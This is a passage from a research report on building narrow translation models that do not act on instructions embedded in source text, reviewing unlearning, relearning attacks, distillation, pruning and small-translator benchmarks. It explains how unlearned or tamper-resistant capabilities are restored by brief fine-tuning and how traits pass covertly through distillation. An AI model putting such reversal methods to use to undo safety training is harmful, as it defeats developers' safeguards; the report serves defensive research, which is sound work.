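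If there is such a pull, translation training might weaken instruction-following fairly easily, because instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining. But translation training is also small compared with pretraining, so a little later training might weaken its effects too. Returning to pretrained behaviour also wouldn't fully remove instruction-following, because base models already connect many requests with suitable responses.

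### What unlearning trains a model to do

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. They minimise a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and α sets how much the retain set counts. L_retain is usually the ordinary training loss.

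Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for the forget term. It reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set, so training makes the unwanted responses less likely. Researchers call the combination with a retain term "gradient difference". The reversed loss has no lower limit. Reducing a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 raises its ordinary loss from 0.7 to 6.9, and at a probability of one in a million the loss is 13.8. Training can therefore continue to damage the model long after the response has become too unlikely to matter. In samples from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), a model trained by gradient ascent to forget copyrighted novels continued passages from them by repeating "Harry" over and over.

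Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), like the circuit breakers that Yunis and colleagues tested, works on the network's internal representations. Its retain term is the same, the squared distance between the new representation h(x) of an input x and the original h₀(x). Its forget term is different:

L_forget = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. Training therefore moves inputs from the forget set towards a single meaningless representation.

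Both methods change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. Such an intervention can suppress an answer while leaving the representation behind it intact.

### Forget and retain sets for a translator

For a body of knowledge, the two sets are fairly easy to tell apart. A developer might put questions about dangerous viruses in one and ordinary web pages in the other. Instruction-following is a behavior, and a translator needs nearly all the abilities behind it, so the two sets are harder to separate. The table gives plausible examples for an English-to-French translator.

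| Input | Response to forget | Response to retain |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message asking for a poem in French about the sea | The poem | None |
| The same request, as text to translate | The poem | The request in French |
| An English poem about the sea, as text to translate | None | A French poem about the sea |
| An instruction to summarise the source text | A summary | None |
| An instruction to use formal address | None | A formal translation |

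The sets overlap in three ways. A poem the model should not write on request may be almost identical to one it should produce as a translation, so gradient ascent would make some of the same words less likely in both cases. A request in the source text belongs to both sets, with a different response in each. Requests for a summary and for formal address both require the model to act on the instruction field.

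RMU has particular trouble with the request in the source text, because its losses depend on the input and ignore the response. If the same input is in both sets, one term moves its representation towards c·u and the other holds it at h₀(x). The best compromise is

h(x) = (c·u + α·h₀(x)) / (1 + α)

which for α = 1 is halfway between a meaningless representation and the original. The translator would probably do badly on that sentence and might still not reliably ignore it. RMU could more easily treat the request differently when it arrives as a chat message, since the surrounding tokens give it a different representation.

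Gradient difference can at least distinguish the two responses, since it would lower the probability of the poem and raise that of the translated request for the same input, much as SecAlign does with its pairs. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) offers some support for matching examples this closely. In its experiments on factual topics, pairing each question to forget with a similar question to retain made forgetting more effective for all the methods tested and had no consistent effect on retained performance.

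A developer also cannot list every request a user might make. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", describes "derived capabilities" that extend beyond the examples that produced them. A model may stop responding to the examples in a forget set but keep the general ability. Yunis and colleagues saw a related problem in task-locking, where fine-tuned models often failed to reject unfamiliar kinds of request.

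No published experiment seems to have tried to unlearn instruction-following itself. Researchers usually try to preserve it. *RapidUn* (2025) reports IFEval scores after unlearning to check for damage, and finds that unlearning can lower them. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the same benchmark as one of several checks on general ability. Because a lower score in these tests is a side effect, it does not show how much instruction-following a deliberate attempt could remove.

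A few studies do target skills or habits. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete as the first framework for unlearning a specific skill, the use of a software tool. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) targets models' habit of agreeing with users. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tries to remove mathematics or coding. In that study, pruning the neurons for coding while trying to keep mathematics made the model produce nonsense, probably because the two skills share neurons. Translation and instruction-following seem likely to share even more neurons.

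### How relearning tests changed the picture

For several years, researchers judged unlearning mainly by whether a model still gave the unwanted answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Suppose a model is meant to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removes this information, the weights afterward should not depend on which year was correct.

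Nobody can check that directly, so they designed a relearning test with independent facts. They made a model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. Retraining could not teach the model the answers in the fifth group, but it could reverse a general tendency to withhold answers. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

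They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning helped little. Even when they ran RMU so hard that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the facts RMU was meant to remove.

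The results were different for facts the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, which were the birthdays of invented people. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so if the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, those two methods may have removed nearly all of the information.

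This difference could matter for a translation model. Instruction tuning is a late round of fine-tuning, so what it added may be easier to remove than what came from pretraining. But the evidence is from one dataset of arbitrary facts, and the link between requests and responses in base models comes from pretraining. Unlearning was least effective on what models learned at that stage.

Later work found that recovery may not require relevant examples. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU-trained model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning for another purpose can also accidentally reverse unlearning. A translation company might do this by updating its model with a new customer's documents. *Rethinking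 Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the cause of such failures. If so, later training on translation data could be risky, because the data contains many questions and commands with the same form as the requests that the model had unlearned.

### More durable unlearning

Several newer methods try to make the change harder to reverse. One starts from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains against unwanted responses but applies less pressure as they become unlikely. NPO can leave a model where a slight change to its weights brings the responses back. The survey describes a version that prepares for such changes during training:

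minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights, ρ limits its size, and λ sets the importance of the retain set. The inner step finds the small change that would do most to restore the forgotten material, and the outer step makes the model forget even after that change. According to the survey, this method is as robust as tamper-resistant safeguards, an earlier and much slower method. But Deeb and Roger note that fine-tuning a small number of added weights can defeat those safeguards, so matching them is a limited achievement. They also tested another method intended to resist fine-tuning. After they tried many learning rates, the protected model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with the same training.

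*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating each number in it separately. The researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten material. With every unlearning objective, the new updates left less of the forgotten text recoverable. The best version stayed close to a model trained only on the retained material. This is encouraging, but a larger retraining set might have recovered more.

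Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, try to locate an ability before removing it. Their method, LOCUS, uses pairs of inputs on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. It swaps internal activity between the two inputs, one component at a time, to find the components that most affect the answer. It then finds the main directions in which the activity differs, removes the part of them that retained abilities don't depend on, and finishes with limited further unlearning.

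The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Retained ability is relative to the original model.

| Method | WMDP accuracy | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Representation method | 42.9% | 94.0% |
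| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

LOCUS did less harm to the rest of the model, but it removed only about 63% of the original advantage over guessing. Retraining also brought some of the knowledge back, though more slowly than with the other methods.

The pairs that LOCUS needs would be easy to make for a translator, since any sentence can serve both as a request and as text to translate. The method also includes a measure of how far the unwanted ability overlaps with retained ones:

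overlap = (1/r) · Σ cos²(θᵢ)

where r is the number of directions that represent the unwanted ability, and the θᵢ are the angles between them and the directions for what the model should keep. With two angles of 60° and 90°, the overlap is 0.125. A value near 1 would mean that a developer could hardly remove instruction-following without damaging translation. Das and Roy found partial overlap for hazardous knowledge, and measuring it for requests and translations would be a useful first step before anyone tried to unlearn instruction-following.

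Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give a reason to doubt that any method based on outputs alone will be enough to erase an ability. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, which is close to the best target such training could have. A few steps of fine-tuning still reversed the unlearning. It was much harder to reverse when they used the unlearned model to train a new network.

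### From facts to a general behaviour

Most of these results concern facts or hazardous knowledge, and Deeb and Roger warn that their test does not cover capabilities. Facts can be independent of one another, so if retraining a model on some of them brings back others, the model must have kept those others. But with skills such as coding and following instructions, training on some examples improves performance on others. A relearning test for either skill therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had it.

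*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes that comparison for two narrow skills, using chess models with up to 163 million parameters and models that write chemical structures as text. The researchers removed a skill by withdrawing its training examples, by gradient ascent or by misdirecting representations. Chemical models that had never been able to close rings of atoms correctly needed 4 to 11 times as much training text to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to regain it. This advantage depended on how far the removal had lowered the skill.

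So skills, like facts, can leave hidden traces. Instruction-following may be even easier to restore than these skills, since Hewitt and colleagues brought out a moderate version of it in a base model with three simple rules. However, the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged the use of instructions while knowledge survived, which suggests that instruction-following is easier to suppress than knowledge. An ability can be both easy to suppress and easy to restore, and research on accidental forgetting makes this the most likely outcome for a translation model.

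Keeping a model's weights private stops outsiders from retraining it, but hidden abilities may still return when the prompt changes. The company would need to test requests in many forms and languages, and repeat those tests after every update, including updates that contain only translations.

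## Moving the skill into a smaller model

Fine-tuning and unlearning start from weights that already support instruction-following, and the ability can survive in them unnoticed. A developer could instead distil the translation skill into a smaller student model without reusing the teacher's weights, or prune the original model into a smaller one.

### What the student copies

In the standard form of distillation, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

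KL(T ‖ S) = Σ p_T(w) · log(p_T(w) / p_S(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, where p_T is the teacher's probability for w and p_S is the student's. The loss is zero only when the two probabilities match for every token.

Suppose the text to translate into French is "Write a poem about the sea". The teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Écris", 0.39 to "Écrivez" and 0.01 to the first word of a poem, while the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forward KL loss is about 0.18. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two models, so it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The loss rises to about 0.43, mainly because the student assigns 0.2 to the poem's first word and the teacher only 0.01. The reverse version therefore penalizes the student more for behavior that is rare in the teacher, such as following instructions in the source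 text.

Developers use both versions. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes a family of small translators from the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent used the forward version to train a separate translator for each group of related languages, then used the reverse version to merge those translators into one model.

Sequence-level distillation is simpler. The teacher translates each source text x, and the student trains on the result, ŷ, as if it were an ordinary reference translation:

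−log p_S(ŷ | x)

If the teacher's translation begins with "Écris", a student trained only on that text doesn't learn what probability the teacher gave "Écrivez". But the developer doesn't need access to those probabilities, so any model behind a public interface can serve as the teacher. Jatmo's training data also came from a teacher in this way.

Google built TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models, largely like this. Google's announcement, *TranslateGemma*, describes distilling knowledge from the company's most advanced models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each chosen text, and a separate model that scores translations picked the best, producing up to 10,000 examples per language pair. Gemini then filtered out badly formatted or wrong translations. Such a filter helps keep a translator narrow as well as accurate.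 If the teacher answers a question in the source text instead of translating it, and the answer stays in the training data, the student is trained to answer questions.

### Three starting points

A student that starts from random weights learns only from its training examples. If these are all translations, the correct output for a request is always the same request in another language. Even when a source text includes a question and its answer, the student only has to translate them. Such a student should end up much like a dedicated translation network, which has no general instruction-following to remove.

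A student model initialized from a base model starts with everything the base model learned in pretraining, including the links between requests and suitable responses that Hewitt and colleagues elicited with three simple rules. Training the student on its teacher's translations is single-task fine-tuning with machine-written data. Even if the student is much smaller than its teacher, its weights can still support instruction-following.

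A pruned student keeps some of the teacher's weights, so it also keeps any abilities those weights still support. If the teacher was a chat model, these may include much of what instruction tuning added.

A small student model might lose its general ability because it has too little capacity to keep it. Fu and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of such a trade in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They trained instruction-tuned models with up to 11 billion parameters on worked solutions from a much larger GPT-3.5 model. The small models got better at school mathematics and worse at general tasks. However, these students started from trained weights, so their lower general scores do not show that the general ability was gone.

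Small size seems to hurt instruction-following more than translation. *IFMTBench* compares general Qwen3.5 models on translations that come with one instruction each. From the 27-billion-parameter model to the 0.8-billion-parameter one, translation quality falls from 82.6 to 70.2, while the instruction-following score falls from 82.5 to 40.9. With several instructions at once, the instruction-following score falls from 78.8 to 7.5. But the smallest model still passes 55% of the prompts in IFEval, so a company that wants a narrow translator can't rely on small size alone to remove instruction-following.

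### Distilling a model after unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested whether a student's starting weights matter. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained an "oracle" on only the English half. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model.

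Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly, so their outputs barely differed. The researchers then retrained the students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates. The student that started with the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean quickly. The one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle, which had never learned Korean, and this is good evidence of erasure. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

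A developer normally has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the resulting model into a new network with random initial weights. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted material as uncertain as possible. In every case the student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

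The quality of the unlearning still mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget. With the uncertainty method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the other student, though more resistant than its own teacher.

The main drawback is cost, since a student with random weights has to learn the wanted abilities all over again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

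θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.212. At this setting, the method mostly shrinks the old weights. With α and β both at 1, it is the same as starting from random weights.

A larger α made it harder to retrain the student on the unwanted ability, but repairing the student took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning the ability as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For a large model, though, even 60% of the pretraining compute is very expensive.

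The results were weaker with less compute. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove hazardous knowledge, with α at only 0.25, and distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The model relearned the hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think more distillation would have helped.

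A translation company would need to restore only the teacher's ability to translate, which should take less data than restoring everything the teacher could do. It might also be able to skip the unlearning step, since a teacher that reliably translates commands already produces the right outputs for the student to copy.

The job is harder in another respect, because translation and instruction-following overlap heavily. Korean can be removed from a model that reads English, and multiplication from one that adds, with much less conflict. Lee and colleagues did not test instruction-following, but their results make it likely that a translator trained from random weights would have no hidden version of it, since it would never have learned it. The results don't support the same conclusion about a student that starts from a base model.

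### Traits that pass through unrelated text

This argument may have a gap, because a teacher's outputs may carry more than their visible content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a developer tells a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then has it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though the lists never mention cats.

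Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the student and the teacher shared the same starting weights. A student like this might pick up a chat model's habits from its translations, even if every translation was correct. The risk is much lower for a student that starts from random weights. UNDO and pruning carry an intermediate risk because both keep part of the teacher.

These experiments do not show whether instruction-following can spread this way. The students were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3, all of which could follow instructions before the training. The trait they picked up was a preference, a much smaller change than a general ability. The 2026 paper also disputes how general the effect is, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA. The paper could examine this only in open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning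 service works.

For translation models, the more ordinary route is probably the greater concern. Xie and colleagues showed that text written by a chat model can teach a base model to follow instructions even if the text contains no instructions. Researchers could test this for translation by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same source texts, one with human translations and the other with translations by the chat version of that model. If the second copy answered more requests afterwards, something in the chat model's translations would have taught it to. Repeating the test with a chat model from an unrelated family would show whether shared starting weights mattered.

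### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a network often doesn't keep each skill in its own set of neurons. This makes pruning less than ideal, because a developer can't always delete the neurons used for answering requests without also deleting some used for translating.

The researchers first trained small networks on two unrelated groups of artificial problems. To keep only the skill of solving one group, they measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on that group, then removed the neurons that mattered least. A short retraining on the same problems recovered some of the lost performance. But the two skills often shared neurons. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. How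 much of it returned varied a good deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers got better results by preparing the network before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted problems with a penalty called the group lasso:

L(θ) = L_wanted(θ) + λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty for a group is λ times the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 has a penalty of 5λ. Reducing that square root from 5 to 4.9 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 0.1 to zero. The penalty can therefore push a weak neuron's weights all the way to zero, unless the neuron is necessary for the wanted task.

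After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The result is promising, but the networks were tiny and the two skills had nothing in common. The penalty would keep any neurons that translation shares with instruction-following.

Michaud and colleagues then compared ways of making small models for more realistic tasks. On recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a larger network gave smaller models with less training data than either distillation or training from scratch. For language, the narrow task was predicting the text of Python files. They pruned Llama 3.2 1B, retrained it on Python, and compared it with new networks that started from random weights. Some of these were trained on Python files alone, and others were trained to match the probabilities predicted by an 8-billion-parameter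 Llama model. For a given size and amount of data, pruning did substantially better than either, although the researchers call this finding tentative.

The comparison partly reflects a head start, because the pruned model kept weights from a very expensive pretraining run while the distilled models were trained from scratch. Reusing weights saves money for a developer who already has a general model, but it could also preserve unwanted abilities.

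The language experiments can't show whether pruning removed other abilities. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their Python models or their digit models on anything outside the narrow task. A pruned model might have predicted Python well and still answered questions about geography. The model they pruned was also a base model, so it had no instruction tuning to lose.

Another of their results suggests that pruning for Python was not very selective. After moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. If the network had kept its Python skill in a separate place, random deletion should have done much worse. If the pruning was not selective, any narrowing would have come mostly from the retraining, which is ordinary single-task fine-tuning on a smaller network.

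### Whether a network can learn one skill alone

Starting from random weights avoids inherited abilities, but some skills may be very hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this can happen. Each of four control bits selects its own group of four bits from a longer string. When only one control bit is on, the network has to give the parity of that group, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, the network has to give the parity of all 16 selected bits.

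Twenty-seven of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple problems and the combined one learned to solve the combined problem within two billion examples. None of another 40 trained only on the combined problem learned it. The network probably learns to compute four separate parities by training on the simple problems. It then needs only the parity of those four results to solve the combined problem, which is far easier than finding a rule for 16 bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation.

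Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. Translation is not like the 16-bit problem, because engineers trained dedicated networks on sentence pairs for years and they worked. But some translations depend on other knowledge. Translating a contract well may require some knowledge of law, which a network might learn more easily from legal texts than from sentence pairs.

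*EnSiTa* (2026) gives a rough idea of when dedicated translation networks can compete with general models. It fine-tuned several models on 25,000 examples of government text in English, Sinhala and Tamil. The 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, Meta's family of translation networks for 200 languages, scored 56.0 on chrF++, which measures overlap with reference translations. The general Gemma 3 models scored 46.5 with 1 billion parameters, 54.6 with 4 billion and 57.1 with 12 billion. A model built with Fairseq, a toolkit for training translation networks, scored only 40.0. NLLB's advantage probably came from its earlier training on a very large number of translations, which a company training a network from scratch would have to repeat.

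*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Llama model worked best when data was scarce, with competitive results from 100,000 sentence pairs per direction. Training a small network from scratch became attractive when computing was limited and there was enough data. So training from scratch is most practical for languages that already have plenty of translations, where a developer can also use a teacher model to produce more.

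### What current small translators achieve

Most of the best small translators are adapted from general pretrained models rather than built from scratch as narrow networks. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Meta with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters that match or beat a general 70-billion-parameter model at translation. They can translate with some success from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, although Meta judges that they understand only a little over 400 sufficiently well. One of the two versions has the encoder–decoder design of a classic translation network, but both build on Llama 3, so neither shows what a network could do without general pretraining.

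Tencent also built its translation models from a general model. *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares the latest ones, which cover 102 languages, with much larger general models. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over two judge models. "Common" means translation between English and 31 other languages, "less common" means translation between English and 64 other languages, and "specialist" means long, knowledge-heavy texts in Chinese and English. The last two rows show large general models, and GPT-6.1 Sol is the only model in the table that reasons before it translates.

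| Model | Common | Less common | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion | 93.6 | 90.4 | 83.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion | 94.8 | 92.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 93.2 | 85.8 | 84.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.6 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

For common languages, a 7-billion-parameter translator comes within two points of the best model in the table. The gap is larger for specialist texts, which the developers attribute to large models being able to store more knowledge. The smallest model also loses much more on less common languages than on common ones. A company that needs only French and German could therefore use a much smaller translator than a company that needs Amharic or translates medical research.

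Small models also need far less computing to run. The largest Hy-MT3 model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a short text of 150 output tokens takes about 0.9 trillion operations. Reasoning before answering can multiply the computing a model needs by more than ten. Tencent compressed the smallest Hy-MT2 model to 440 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

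Small differences in the table mean little. Tencent ran the evaluation itself, and one of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models being evaluated. The reasoning version of that model ranked first on the overall average with these two judges. With a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it ranked fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first.

TranslateGemma is a clearer example of how a small translator's quality can look better than it is. Google announced that the 12-billion-parameter version outperforms the general 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It scores 3.60 against the larger model's 4.04 on MetricX, an automatic metric where lower is better. But Google had used a version of MetricX both to select the training translations and to reward the model. When professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, the small translator did better than the larger general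 model on two, equally well on one and worse on seven. The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma did better than the general model of the same size on seven of the ten.

None of these figures isolates how much is lost by starting from random weights. Measuring that would require training two networks of the same size on the same translations, one from random weights and one from a base model, and comparing both their translation quality and their response to requests. Tencent's comparison does not establish what runs behind Microsoft's service, so Microsoft's scores are not clear evidence of what a dedicated network can do.

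### Whether the small translators still follow other instructions

*Hy-MT2* reports general instruction-following scores for finished translation models. The next table pairs each one with a general Gemma 4 model of roughly similar size. Multi-IF tests instruction-following over several turns of conversation. The last column shows how well the models follow instructions about translation.

| Model | IFEval | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn | Translation instructions |
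|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 1.8 billion | 80.2 | 70.5 | 35.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 80.4 | 80.8 | 63.8 | 57.6 |
| Hy-MT2, 7 billion | 86.1 | 79.5 | 54.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.8 | 86.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion | 89.8 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.8 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 79.2 |

The translators do as well as the general models on single requests in IFEval. They fall behind in longer conversations, especially the smallest translator, but are better at following instructions about translation. So a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters can translate capably and still carry out most simple requests.

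Tencent intended this. In the last stage of distillation, it added general instructions to the training data and used its general chat model as the teacher for them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what distillation would do without that second teacher. But it shows that a small network can hold both abilities, so there is less reason to hope that limited capacity will force one of them out.

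The same training also discouraged the model from abandoning its task, because during reinforcement learning a judge gave a score of zero to any output that did not carry out the requested translation. Hy-MT3's developers still counted instruction-following errors in 16.5% of the largest Hy-MT2 model's outputs on 5,000 texts from real use, compared with 9.8% for its successor. They attribute much of the improvement to the new model no longer completing or extending the source text on its own, which is more typical of a base model than a chat model. The texts were ordinary, so these figures do not measure how often injections succeed.

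Some older small translators are much less responsive to instructions. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) gave Tower-7B-v0.2, a translator built on Llama 2, guidelines for translating informal posts. The guidelines hardly changed its output and raised quality by at most 0.6 COMET points. The researchers concluded that the model tended to ignore the guidelines and keep to its own style. But the guidelines only covered how to translate, so this result does not show that Tower would ignore a request for a poem.

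There is less evidence on TranslateGemma, which Google also designed to keep its general abilities. Generic instructions and responses made up 30% of its main fine-tuning data, and one of the rewards in its later training covered reasoning and instruction-following. The technical report measures translation of text and of words in images, but no general instruction-following score seems to be available from Google or anyone else.

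The apparent restriction is partly in the software around the model. The standard template accepts a source language, a target language and the material to translate, and returns an error for unsupported languages. The model card, Google's *translategemma 27b it*, notes that the model may also respond well to other kinds of prompt, such as a request to correct an existing translation. Google doesn't officially support these prompts and they don't work with the template, but anyone who downloads the weights can write them by hand and send them to the model directly.
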